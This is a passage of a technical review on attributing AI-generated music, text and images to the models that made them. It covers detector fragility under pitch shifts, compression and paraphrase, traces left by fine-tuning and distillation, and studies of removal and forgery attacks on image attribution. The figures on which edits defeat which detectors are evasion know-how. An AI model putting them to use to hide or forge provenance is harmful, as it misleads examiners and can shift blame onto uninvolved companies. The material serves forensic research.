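The speech studies above either identify a clip's source or determine whether two clips share one. Most music studies test only whether a machine made the track. One exception is FakeMusicCaps, which Comanducci and colleagues built for attribution as well as detection. *MUSEBENCH* describes it as a set of about 27,000 tracks from several generator families. Detection studies are still relevant to attribution, because a detector that learns one generator's trace and fails on another's shows that the traces differ.

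As with images, subject matter and file format can mislead a classifier. For example, the real tracks might be mostly classical and the generated ones mostly pop. File format can be a problem too, since the generator Riffusion exported all its songs at the same MP3 quality.

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), researchers at the streaming service Deezer, avoided both problems. Many music generators end with an autoencoder's decoder, so the researchers ran 25,000 real tracks through nine versions of four autoencoder designs, including EnCodec and DAC, without generating any new music. They then saved each copy at the original's bitrate. Each copy has the same melody, performers and file format as the original, so the main remaining difference is what the autoencoder did to the sound.

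A small neural network, given 0.8 seconds of audio at a time, distinguished originals from copies with 99.8% accuracy. It also detected 99.9% of snippets from tracks that MusicGen had composed from text prompts, although it had never been trained on a fully generated track. MusicGen uses EnCodec, whose trace the network had already been trained to detect.

Afchar and colleagues then trained a new detector on each version alone. A detector trained on EnCodec at one quality setting usually recognised EnCodec at other settings, but detectors almost never recognised a design they weren't trained on. This is good indirect evidence that each family of decoders leaves a distinctive trace in music. The detectors only classified music as real or machine-made, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a program could identify the decoder.

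### Altered tracks

The same detector was fragile. The table shows how often it gave the right answer after ordinary changes that it hadn't trained on. EnCodec and DAC are at their highest quality settings, and the Griffin-Lim version rebuilds the sound from a spectrogram:

| Change | EnCodec | DAC | Griffin-Lim | Real tracks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
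| Reverberation | 95.9% | 93.7% | 91.2% | 99.7% |
| Pitch shifted by up to two semitones | 1.2% | 1.7% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| White noise | 23.0% | 50.3% | 11.9% | 99.9% |
| AAC compression at 64 kb/s | 0.8% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 99.7% |

Scores near zero mean that the detector confidently classified machine-made tracks as real. It apparently looks for the traces it learned in training and labels a track real when it finds none. An overall score would hide this failure, because the detector still scores 66.6% after a pitch shift when tested on equal numbers of real and machine-made tracks. Further training on altered tracks restored its accuracy, but Afchar and colleagues point out that other alterations will always be possible.

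Changing the pitch or speed does so much damage because it moves the spectral peaks. If a track has peaks at 8,000 and 11,200 Hz, playing it 10% faster moves them to 8,800 and 12,320 Hz. A detector that checks fixed frequencies then looks in the wrong places. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, solve this for speed changes with a logarithmic frequency scale. Multiplying every frequency by α gives

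log(αf) = log f + log α

so all the peaks move by the same distance and the pattern keeps its shape. Their detector slides a learned pattern along the scale and scores the best match. The position of the match also reveals how much someone changed the speed.

The method had an F1 score of 0.986 on tracks by the commercial generator Suno v5 played at 0.7 to 1.4 times their normal speed. An earlier Deezer method that checks fixed frequencies scored 0.675, even after training on speed-changed tracks. Pitch shifting that preserves a track's length reduced the new method's F1 score to 0.279. Its AUC was still 0.963, so the trace was often detectable, but the threshold no longer suited the scores. Dugelay and colleagues say their detector also needs retraining for each new generator, because each architecture leaves different peaks.

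*MUSEBENCH* confirms the weakness on a larger scale, testing 11 detectors on human music and on generated tracks in matching styles. A version of Deezer's peak-based detector missed 93.6% of generated tracks after changes to pitch or timing, but only 5.2% after changes to loudness. Another detector, AST, missed 4.2% after the pitch and timing changes but 24.9% after MP3 compression. The detectors rely on different parts of the trace, so no single alteration defeats all of them.

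### Unfamiliar music

*MUSEBENCH* also leaves one generator at a time out of training. Several spectrogram-based detectors still often reached 95% accuracy on the omitted generator, with human and generated music weighted equally. Afchar and colleagues found that detectors don't transfer between decoders. The results may differ because the training set in *MUSEBENCH* contained nine other generators, some of them related. MusicGen, MAGNeT and JASCO were trained on much of the same licensed music, which *MUSEBENCH* suggests may explain the transfer. MusicGen and MAGNeT also share EnCodec's decoder, so the test can't separate the effect of shared training data from that of a shared decoder.

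The same detectors did badly on unfamiliar human music. AST correctly accepted 79.8% of 8,672 tracks uploaded before 2010 as human, and most of the others accepted fewer than 60%. They had apparently learned what the human tracks in their training set sounded like. Deezer's peak-based detector accepted 94.4%, but it missed many tracks from some omitted generators.

*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) tests four detectors on a smaller set of tracks and reports results by source. The public version of Deezer's detector caught 96.8% of Suno's tracks and 87.5% of those by Udio, another commercial generator, but only 33.2% of tracks from a third group of nine sources. It also wrongly flagged 2.0% of one set of human music and 21.1% of another. The best detector overall, ArtifactNet, appears to be Oh's own. It caught 92.6% of tracks from the third group but only 65.0% of Udio's.

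## Does the trace survive fine-tuning and distillation?

Part of the trace usually survives. A fine-tuned image model normally keeps its base model's decoder, so its images still carry the decoder's mark. A language model trained on another model's outputs picks up some of that model's style. Further training also adds new differences, so an examiner may be able to trace a variant to its origin and still tell the two apart.

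### Tracing a variant and telling it apart

Suppose a base model uses "the" 60 times per 1,000 words, a fine-tuned variant 57 times, and a model from another family 45 times (these rates are invented). An examiner with samples from the base model and the model from the other family will trace the variant's text to the base, because 57 is much closer to 60 than to 45. Detecting the smaller difference between the variant and the base takes more text.

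The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence per word. If we count only "the" and group all other words together, the divergence is about 0.00155 between the variant and the outsider and 0.00008 between the variant and the base. The examiner therefore needs about 19 times as much text to rule out the base as to rule out the outsider.

Fine-tuning can also change a model so much that its origin becomes hard to detect. Sun and colleagues removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma by training both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. In speech, Pîrlogeanu and colleagues tested a method that often failed to recognise an architecture after further training gave it a voice absent from the known examples.

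A distilled model has two origins, the network its developers started from and the teacher model whose outputs they trained it on, and a test can find one but miss the other.

### Related language models

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how attribution gets harder as the candidates become more alike. They collected answers from 19 models to 799 open-ended prompts and described each answer with four sets of features:

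- length, layout, punctuation and repetition
- grammar and range of vocabulary
- short sequences of words and characters
- an embedding, which mostly captures meaning

A logistic regression, which adds up the features with learned weights, then predicted the source. The researchers put all the answers to a given prompt in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier couldn't gain from having seen a test prompt during training.

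With one model from each of eight families, the combined features gave 81.4% accuracy, where chance is 12.5%. Pairs of Llama models were much harder to separate, with chance at 50%:

| Pair | What differs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | size | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | size and release | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | release | 66.4% |
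| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | size and generation | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | size and generation | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | size and generation | 72.1% |

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score is 0.79 for the eight families and 0.23 to 0.44 for the Llama pairs. Even the lowest score isn't luck, since each pair had 1,598 answers. But a classifier that gets two in five answers wrong isn't much use for tracing a single answer.

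Text from the old and new releases of the 70B model differed more than text from the 8B and 70B models did. That fits the earlier finding that models of different sizes in the same family produce similar text.

Two Llama models are hard to tell apart partly because the prompt affects an answer far more than the choice between them does. To remove much of the prompt's influence, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the candidate models' answers to a prompt and subtracted that average from each embedding. This raised the accuracy of distinguishing Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B from 59.7% to 73.3%. An examiner can rarely do this with a disputed text, because it requires every candidate's answer to the same prompt.

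### Students and their teachers

Modarres and colleagues also tried to distinguish the outputs of three student models from those of their teachers. Accuracy was 74.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B, 77.9% for Gemma 2 27B and its student Gemma 2 2B, and 99.6% for Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B. They conclude that distillation can leave a strong signature of its own.

I think the tests show only that a student isn't a copy of its teacher. The Mistral pair probably differs in something crude, because length, layout, punctuation and repetition were enough for 99.3% accuracy. In all three pairs, the student is also smaller than the teacher, and its final training may have been different. Showing that distillation leaves a mark would require comparing the student with a similar model of the same size that had no teacher.

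### A LoRA correction at different strengths

LoRA allows a finer test, because anyone can turn its correction up or down after training. Modarres and colleagues ran each model with the weights

W(α) = W₀ + αΔW

where W₀ is the base model's weights, ΔW is the trained correction and α is its strength. At α = 0 the model is the unchanged base, and at α = 1 it has the full correction. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, trained a correction for each on two sets of maths problems, and tested seven strengths from 0.05 to 1.

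The adapted models became steadily easier to tell from their bases as the adaptation strength increased. Models at neighbouring strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama, accuracy stayed close to chance at most steps.

A rough calculation explains how both can happen. For small changes, the divergence between two models grows with the square of the change, so if the full correction gives c units of evidence per word, a step of 0.2 gives

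0.2² × c = 0.04c

An examiner would then need 25 times as much text to separate strengths of 0.8 and 1 as to separate the fully adapted model from its base. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because some neighbouring strengths in the middle of its range were clearly distinguishable and the differences shrank again at higher strengths. Equal changes in the weights evidently don't always produce equal changes in the writing.

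Tracing is therefore likely to identify a lightly adapted model as its base model, which is the right family but the wrong variant. The experiment covers only corrections for maths, and a correction that teaches a new writing style would presumably be easier to detect.

### Recognising the teacher

If students resemble their teachers, their writing might reveal an undisclosed teacher. *Who's Behind the Text* tested this with ATLAS, which learns to imitate each model family and checks which imitation best predicts a text. The paper trained ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then ran it on six public models whose reported teachers came from those families. Each family had two students, built on different base models.

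For each text, they calculated how much family k's version improved on the original network's predictions. This gain, gₖ, is the difference in average log-probability per token. They then compared it with the usual gain on texts by Mistral and Llama models, which belong to none of the three families:

zₖ = (gₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the gain on those unrelated texts. The family with the highest z is the answer. With invented numbers for two families:

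| | Claude | GPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain on the student's text | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Mean gain on unrelated texts | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| z | 1.0 | 2.5 |

GPT is the better answer because its version does unusually well on this text. Claude's version has the larger gain, but it also predicts unrelated texts fairly well.

For each of the six students, ATLAS picked the right teacher more often than any other, in 63.3% to 93.6% of the student's texts. Random guesses among three families would get all six right about once in 729 attempts. The two GPT students started from Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the teacher's style was detectable with two different base models. Neither base model was a candidate, so the test can't show whether the students also kept a trace of their base models.

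The researchers also counted the texts that no family's version predicted better than the original network did. These made up at most 30.2% of any student's texts. The share was 68.2% for Falcon3 7B and 74.6% for Granite 3.0 8B, two models with no reported distillation from the three families, so ATLAS doesn't find a teacher for every model.

The results for seven widely used models with no confirmed teacher are harder to interpret. ATLAS matched 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts to Claude, along with 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's. It matched 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT. Almost none of the seven models' texts fell into the "no family" group.

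Attribution depends heavily on which candidates are allowed. When Desai and colleagues let Claude Fable 5.2 name any lab, it traced 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts to its maker, Moonshot. K2.6 may write more like Claude than like GPT or Gemini and still have a recognisable style of its own, so both results can be right.

The comparison models are also a weak control. Falcon3 and Granite 3.0 date from 2024, and newer models may simply have more in common with the recent GPT, Claude and Gemini texts that ATLAS trained on. A recent model that certainly didn't learn from any of the three would be a better control, but it may be hard to find because so much online text now comes from them.

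### Resemblance or a familiar name?

Desai and colleagues gave their judges no list of candidates, yet the three strongest judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

Desai and colleagues point out that this agrees with public reports of distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba of distilling Claude. According to a US government advisory, Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5. Elon Musk testified that xAI, which makes Grok, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

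Musk's testimony is the most convincing of these reports because it was an admission about his own company. Anthropic is an interested party. The reports on Alibaba and MiniMax name both Claude and GPT as teachers, so they would have been consistent with either verdict.

Another possibility is that judges name a familiar lab when they don't recognise a model. Every judge's training data ended before some of these models came out, and Desai and colleagues found that this kind of guessing is common. When the judges attributed an open model's text to Claude, their explanations usually cited few of the traits that set Claude apart.

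Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three judges noted the same dry wit they found in Claude's texts. Opus 5.5 also mentioned endings that return to the opening, and Gemini 4 Argon mentioned dashes with spaces around them. The judges cited these traits far less often for earlier Kimi and GLM models.

Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, almost as many as for K3, but found far fewer of Claude's traits in them. If the judges were inventing reasons to fit verdicts they had already reached, that should have affected K2 as much as K3.

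Desai and colleagues also compared the models' style without using the judges' verdicts, and found the same shifts towards Claude and GPT even after removing the dense style that many recent models share. So K3's resemblance to Claude is probably real. But the comparison doesn't show how K3 acquired it, since a model could also pick up Claude's habits from Claude-generated text on the web.

A model may also have learned from more than one teacher. ATLAS matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT, while Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek concerns Claude. If a model learned from both, a method that reports only the closest match would miss the other.

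### Why image variants keep a family trace

Related image models leave similar traces for a more mechanical reason, which is that they share a decoder. Fine-tuning usually changes only the denoiser, so the decoder's mark stays the same. A LoRA applied to the denoiser should also preserve that mark, however much it changes the style of the images.

*DNA* uses this to define a family as a group of models with the same autoencoder or highly compatible ones. HiDream shares the Flux autoencoder, so it would belong to the Flux family whether or not its denoiser descends from a Flux model's. A positive result therefore narrows down which decoder was used but doesn't show where the denoiser came from.

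### Finding the family, then the variant

*DNA* describes a white-box method that first looks for the autoencoder and then for the denoiser.

To find the family, it passes the image through each candidate autoencoder twice and measures how much each pass changes it. The score is the ratio

r = (change in first pass) / (change in second pass)

A picture from that autoencoder's decoder is already something the decoder can produce, so both passes change it by a similar small amount. A picture from elsewhere changes a lot in the first pass, which moves it towards what the decoder can produce, and much less in the second. For example, changes of 4 and 3.8 units give an r of about 1.05, while changes of 12 and 4 units give an r of 3.

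The method adjusts the ratio for how smooth the picture is, then compares the result with a threshold for each family, set from 100 known images. It assigns the picture to a family only if exactly one family passes, and otherwise returns "unknown".

To find the variant, the method compresses the image to a representation z₀, adds random noise ε, and asks each denoiser in the family to predict that noise:

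zₜ = aₜz₀ + bₜε

errorⱼ = ‖ε − fⱼ(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here aₜ and bₜ set the mix of image and noise at level t, fⱼ is the denoiser of variant j, and c is a caption that another model writes for the image. A denoiser should make smaller errors on images it helped to create. The method averages the errors over several noise samples and noise levels, corrects for some denoisers making larger errors in general, and picks the variant with the lowest score. For newer models trained by flow matching, such as Flux, the denoiser predicts ε − z₀ instead.

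The researchers tested this on 24 models, with 500 test images from each:

| Family | Variants | Right family | Right variant, given the family | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 5 | 98.8% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 4 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.x | 4 | 89.9% | 95.8% | 86.3% |
| SDXL | 4 | 89.2% | 97.0% | 87.1% |
| Flux.1 | 4 | 89.2% | 99.3% | 88.6% |
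| Flux.2 | 3 | 88.8% | 92.4% | 82.4% |

The average accuracy for both answers was 89.1%, compared with under 1% for random guessing. Some of the variants, including two smaller versions of SDXL, are distilled, so distillation didn't remove the family trace or make the variants impossible to tell apart.

*DNA* also helps answer whether the trace comes from a model's weights or its generation settings, which the image classifiers left open. Within each of the Stable Diffusion 1.x, Stable Diffusion 2.x and Flux.2 families, all variants used the same settings, and the method still told them apart. The researchers then changed the sampling procedure and number of steps for SDXL and Flux.1 without recalibrating the method. Given the right family, it still picked the right variant at least 94.6% of the time. For this method, at least, most of the evidence must come from the weights.

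The caption matters more. Without it, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 65.5% among the Stable Diffusion 1.x variants and from 99.3% to 88.4% among the Flux.1 variants. Both lower figures are still far above chance, so the denoisers leave evidence that can be detected without a caption.

Unlisted variants are a serious weakness. When the researchers removed one variant at a time from the list and set the threshold to accept 95% of images from the others, the method rejected only 20.3% of images from the missing variant. It will probably attribute images from a new fine-tuned model to a listed variant in the same family. Ordinary JPEG compression also damages the family step much more than the variant step, so the method can fail before it compares the denoisers.

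### Is the image alone enough?

*Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses* argues that close variants of a model produce images too similar to identify their source, and that an examiner should study the denoisers instead. It builds on earlier work showing that diffusion models trained on different images can learn nearly the same denoising function. If they do, their outputs should be nearly indistinguishable too.

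Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 share an autoencoder and nearly all their weights. Researchers generated 500 images with each and trained simple classifiers on the pixels or the frequency spectrum to tell the two sets apart. The classifiers did little better than chance.

Their own method, Spectral Denoising Signatures, adds noise limited to one band of frequencies to the compressed image. It then measures how the denoiser's prediction errors spread across eight bands. Repeating this for every band, three noise strengths and five noise levels gives

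8 × 8 × 3 × 5 = 960

numbers, which form the signature. A linear classifier separated the two models' signatures with 99.9% accuracy.

According to the paper's formula, the signature of a disputed image comes from the denoiser of the model that made it, but an examiner doesn't know which model that was. If the tests followed this formula, the classifier may have recognised the denoiser instead of a trace in the image.

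The results with damaged images support the same conclusion. In one test, heavily blurring the images raised accuracy from 96.2% to 99.9%, although blur should destroy most of an image's evidence about its source. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect it if the image hardly affected the method's answer. The method's 99.9% score among eight models therefore isn't good evidence that a picture retains its denoiser's trace.

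*DNA* provides better evidence because it runs every candidate denoiser on the same image. The denoisers stay the same for every image, so only a difference between the images can change the answer. Its score of 95.1% among five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x means that even very close variants produce distinguishable images.

Whether a black-box classifier can use that evidence is less clear. Raw-Patch Attribution, the patch classifier of Livne and colleagues, was right for 98.9% of images on DRAGON, which includes several close relatives of SDXL. That seems to contradict the near-chance results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, but the two tests differ in almost every respect:

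| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 1.5 | Raw-Patch Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | two models with nearly identical weights | 25 models, some closely related |
| Input | whole images | patches of 64 by 64 pixels |
| Classifier | linear rules and a nearest-neighbour vote | convolutional network |
| Images per model | 500 in total | 750 for training |
| Generation settings | identical | each model's defaults |

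The type of classifier could explain much of the gap. A linear rule gives each pixel position a fixed weight, so it can miss a texture that appears in a different place in every image. A spectrum handles shifts better but mixes all parts of the image together. Livne and colleagues also got far worse results from whole images than from patches. A near-chance score from simple whole-image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that the images contain no trace.

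But the relationship between the candidates matters too. *DNA* also tested DE-FAKE, which doesn't use the candidates' model files, by having it pick the variant after *DNA*'s own method had chosen the family. The two methods together got both the family and the variant right for only 29.9% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.x, compared with about 60% from each of the other five families. Guessing among the five Stable Diffusion 1.x variants would give about 20%. Identical settings can't be the main reason for the low score, because the variants within Stable Diffusion 2.x and Flux.2 also shared settings.

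DE-FAKE is a much weaker classifier than Raw-Patch Attribution, so its failure doesn't prove that the five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x can't be told apart. The obvious next test is to train a patch classifier on images from those versions, generated with the same settings and prompts. I expect it to do much better than DE-FAKE but worse than it did on DRAGON.

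## Does the trace survive editing, compression and paraphrase?

An ordinary edit usually weakens a generator's trace without erasing it. After a single edit, one image method still picked the right generator out of seven about 85% of the time. A text classifier picked the right language model out of eight for 55.9% of answers, even after the answers had been fully paraphrased and stripped of formatting and punctuation. Several edits in a row weaken the trace much more. Deliberate attacks are even more serious because they can make one generator's image look like another's.

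### What edits do to a picture

JPEG compression describes each 8-by-8-pixel block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 20, a pattern of strength 125 becomes 120, a change too small to notice, while a faint one of strength 7 becomes 0. The steps are usually largest for the finest patterns, where much of a generator's trace lies. *FAIR* (2026) notes that heavy compression also adds visible edges between the blocks.

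Resizing a picture removes some patterns and changes the spacing of the rest. If a picture shrinks to three quarters of its width and height, a pattern that repeated every eight pixels now repeats every six. A program that checks fixed frequencies then checks the wrong ones, as it does with music played at a different speed. Shrinking the picture to half its width and height removes any pattern that repeated every two pixels, because the smaller picture has too few pixels to hold it.

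The most harmful edit varies by method. *TextRich* (2026) tested a detector called NPR on images by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. NPR detected almost none of them after JPEG compression, but blur hardly affected it. By contrast, the version of Raw-Patch Attribution that Livne and colleagues trained on damaged images did worst under heavy blur.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, measured the effect of 12 kinds of edit on attribution. For each of seven image models, they tested how well a method could separate that model's images from real photographs and from the other six models' images. The table shows the average AUC (guessing scores 0.5) for their method, SpCon, and for AEDR, the older method that uses the candidate models' autoencoders. Each edit is at the strongest setting they tried.

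| Edit | AEDR | SpCon | Did SpCon train on a milder version? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.997 | 1.000 | |
| Colours faded | 0.992 | 1.000 | no |
| JPEG compression | 0.819 | 0.958 | yes |
| Blur | 0.798 | 0.962 | yes |
| Added noise | 0.575 | 0.920 | yes |
| Flipped | 0.603 | 0.948 | no |
| Shrunk to 5/8 of its width and height | 0.522 | 0.900 | yes |
| Cropped to 5/8, then enlarged again | 0.509 | 0.754 | no |

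AEDR's score falls to 0.603 when images are flipped, presumably because an autoencoder reproduces its own images well only in their original orientation. Flipping moves pixels without changing their values, so it destroys no evidence, and an examiner could solve the problem by trying every orientation. Compression, however, permanently removes some detail by rounding it to zero.

### Training on damaged images

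Like *DNA*'s test for a model's family, AEDR and SpCon compare how much an image changes in two passes through a candidate's autoencoder. AEDR relies mainly on the ratio between the two total changes. SpCon splits each change into 16 frequency bands for each of the three colours and compares the passes within each band:

z = log E₁ − log E₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the energies of the first and second changes in that band. This gives 48 numbers instead of one.

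Suppose there are only two bands, with energies of 8 and 2 in the first pass and 4 and 2 in the second. The overall ratio is 10/6, or 1.67, and the ratios within the bands are 2 and 1. If an edit cuts both energies in the first band to a quarter, the overall ratio drops to 4/3, or 1.33, but the ratios within the bands are still 2 and 1.

Real edits rarely affect both passes so evenly, so Wang and colleagues also fitted SpCon to images with six kinds of edit at medium strength. They then fitted AEDR's single number to the same examples, in a version of the test with no examples from the competing generators. Its AUC averaged 0.744 across the edits, compared with 0.939 for SpCon, so training on edited images doesn't explain all of SpCon's advantage.

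SpCon correctly identified which of the seven models had made an image for 99.8% of unedited images, about 85% of images with one edit, and 87.2% of images sent through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. SpCon's AUC fell from 0.984 after one edit to 0.863 after two and 0.643 after three, so it may not work on a picture that several people have cropped, resized and reposted. It also can't reliably distinguish models that share an autoencoder.

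A detector trained on edited images can again learn to recognise file formats instead of generated images if only some of the sources are edited. A detector described in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) was trained on real photographs saved as JPEGs and on reconstructions of photographs, and it learned to recognise JPEG compression.

### Removing a language model's habits

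Modarres and colleagues altered text in a similar way, using answers from eight models, each from a different family. To remove the more obvious clues, they first cut up to 15 words from each end of an answer, then removed formatting such as headings and lists, and finally removed punctuation, symbols and capital letters. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase either about a third of the sentences or the whole answer. They told it to change the wording and sentence structure but keep every fact, the tone, the approximate length and the general arrangement of paragraphs and lists.

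The table shows how often a classifier identified the right model. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. "Layout" also covers length, punctuation and repetition, and "words" means short sequences of words and characters.

| Version of the answer | Layout | Grammar and vocabulary | Words | Embedding | All features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
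| Ends removed | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting removed too | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Punctuation and capitals removed too | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| A third of sentences paraphrased | 50.9% | 58.2% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, then all three removals | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

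Layout evidence survives editing less well than word choice. The three removals reduce the score for layout from 0.46 to 0.15 and the score for words from 0.77 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can remove much of the layout evidence unintentionally by pasting an answer into a plain-text box, which leaves the choice of words intact.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points for the word features and only 4 for the layout features, because the paraphraser had to keep the lists and paragraphs. Paraphrasing also keeps the content and much of its order, which helps explain why the embedding still identifies the model 57.8% of the time.

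The two treatments damage different evidence, so they do more harm together than either does alone. With all features, the score on the same scale falls from 0.79 to 0.50. The trace survived better in Persian and Chinese, where accuracy after both treatments was 66.5% and 67.3%, but accuracy in those languages was also slightly higher before any changes.

Little evidence remains for telling closely related models apart. After both treatments, the classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B with only 54.7% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

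### Short answers and rewriting tasks

Modarres and colleagues also tested how much of an answer the classifier needs, using only answers of at least 400 words that had been through both treatments. Accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle, about 27% with the last 50 words, and about 50% with the whole answer. At every length below the full answer, the end of the answer gave the highest accuracy, perhaps because models end their answers differently.

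The task matters as much as the length. The researchers trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which had 40 prompts for each of five tasks. The answers were unedited:

| Task | Accuracy (chance 12.5%) |
| --- | --- |
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining four notes into one answer | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a passage | 35.9% |

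A rewriting prompt supplies the content and much of the vocabulary. If the passage is about interest rates, all eight models will write "interest rates", so the phrase won't help distinguish them. Rewriting leaves far fewer choices open to each model than writing a story does, so there are fewer places for its characteristic patterns to appear.

Some of the trace remains. Accuracy on rewriting was 30.3% with the embedding alone. The same prompt adjustment that helped separate the Llama models raised it to 48.8%, but that adjustment requires every candidate's answer to the prompt.

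The classifier correctly identified Claude Haiku 4.5 much more often than GPT-4.1. It recognised 75% of Claude's rewritten passages and all of its answers based on notes, compared with 12.5% and 15% for GPT-4.1. Claude's writing may be more distinctive in these tasks, or the classifier may have labelled text as Claude's more often regardless of which model wrote it.

Many people use language models to polish their own drafts, which is a rewriting task. Attribution is therefore likely to be unreliable for much everyday machine-assisted writing, even if nobody tries to hide the source.

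### When the paraphraser is also a candidate

Paraphrasing did much more damage in an older experiment. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, collected texts from people and six language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. They trained classifiers on half of the original texts, then had four programs paraphrase the other half three times in succession.

The best classifier's F1 score fell from 0.77 on the original texts to 0.33 after one paraphrase by ChatGPT and 0.29 after three. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.61 on the originals, but did slightly better than the others on ChatGPT's paraphrases, at 0.35.

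How the classifiers were trained probably explains much of the difference from the newer results. Tripto and colleagues trained their classifiers only on original texts, while Modarres and colleagues appear to have trained each classifier on text altered in the same way as the test text. An examiner who doesn't know whether someone has paraphrased a text faces conditions closer to those of the older, harder test.

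The classifier attributed most of ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT and most of PaLM 2's to PaLM 2, but after paraphrases by Dipper, its errors were spread fairly evenly across the candidates. Dipper is a dedicated paraphrasing program and wasn't one of the candidates. When Tripto and colleagues counted ChatGPT as the author of the texts it had paraphrased, the score fell by only 6.9%.

The comparison was much easier in the older test, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with the finding that rewriting tasks leave little trace. Most of the older test's candidates were early models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, so text polished by ChatGPT stood out from theirs. Modarres and colleagues tried to identify which of eight recent models had done the rewriting, and all eight rewrite competently.

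### Removal and forgery

People who paraphrase a text or compress a picture usually aren't trying to affect its trace, but someone spreading a harmful image may want to interfere with it. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 attribution methods on images from 12 generators against removal attacks, which make a method miss the true source, and forgery attacks, which make it attribute the image to a source the attacker chose.

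Removing the trace often succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker had full access, and more than 50% of the time without it. Forgery was harder, and its success varied widely with the generator being imitated. According to a statement by the University of Edinburgh, where both researchers work, half of the generators were vulnerable to forgery, and people couldn't see the changes to the images. In several cases, ordinary compression, resizing or blur hid the source. None of the 14 methods was both accurate and robust against every type of attack.

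A later paper by the same researchers says that the access categories refer to the program that does the attribution, although the university describes full access as knowledge of the image generator. This makes the 80% figure more worrying, because researchers usually publish how their attribution methods work, so an attacker may be able to build an exact copy of the program.

Removing a trace mainly protects the guilty. An examiner may be unable to say where the image came from, but a program that can answer "none of these" may still avoid a false accusation. Forging a trace shifts the blame to a particular company or model that had nothing to do with the image. The "none of these" option doesn't help then, because the program will confidently match a good forgery to the wrong source.

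The possibility of forgery also weakens genuine matches as evidence, because a company whose model made an image can claim that someone forged the trace. Even a low forgery success rate matters, because an attacker who can run the attribution program can discard every attempt that fails and use one that succeeds.

### Keeping part of the test secret

In their later paper, *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez propose a method that makes such attacks harder by hiding part of the test. For each candidate generator, the examiner uses a secret key to choose 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256-pixel image. A neural network then learns to predict those 32 values from the whole image, training only on that generator's output.

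To attribute a new image x, the program calculates each network's average squared error,

eⱼ(x) = (1/32) Σ (predicted value − actual value)²

where the sum runs over the 32 secret positions for generator j. The generator with the smallest error is the answer. Each network has learned how nearby and distant pixels tend to be related in one generator's images, so its predictions are usually worse for images from other generators.

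An attacker who knows the method but not the key can train similar networks. These will almost certainly predict different colour values from the examiner's networks, so changes that mislead the attacker's networks have little effect on the examiner's.

The researchers tested SPRINT on two sets of face generators. One contained 12 generators that use a variety of techniques. The other contained six checkpoints of StyleGAN2 that differed only in the number of training photographs and in how the developers had altered those photographs during training. The attack columns show the highest success rate among the deliberate attacks:

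| Candidates | Chance | Accuracy on unaltered images | Removal | Forgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 varied generators | 8.3% | 99.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
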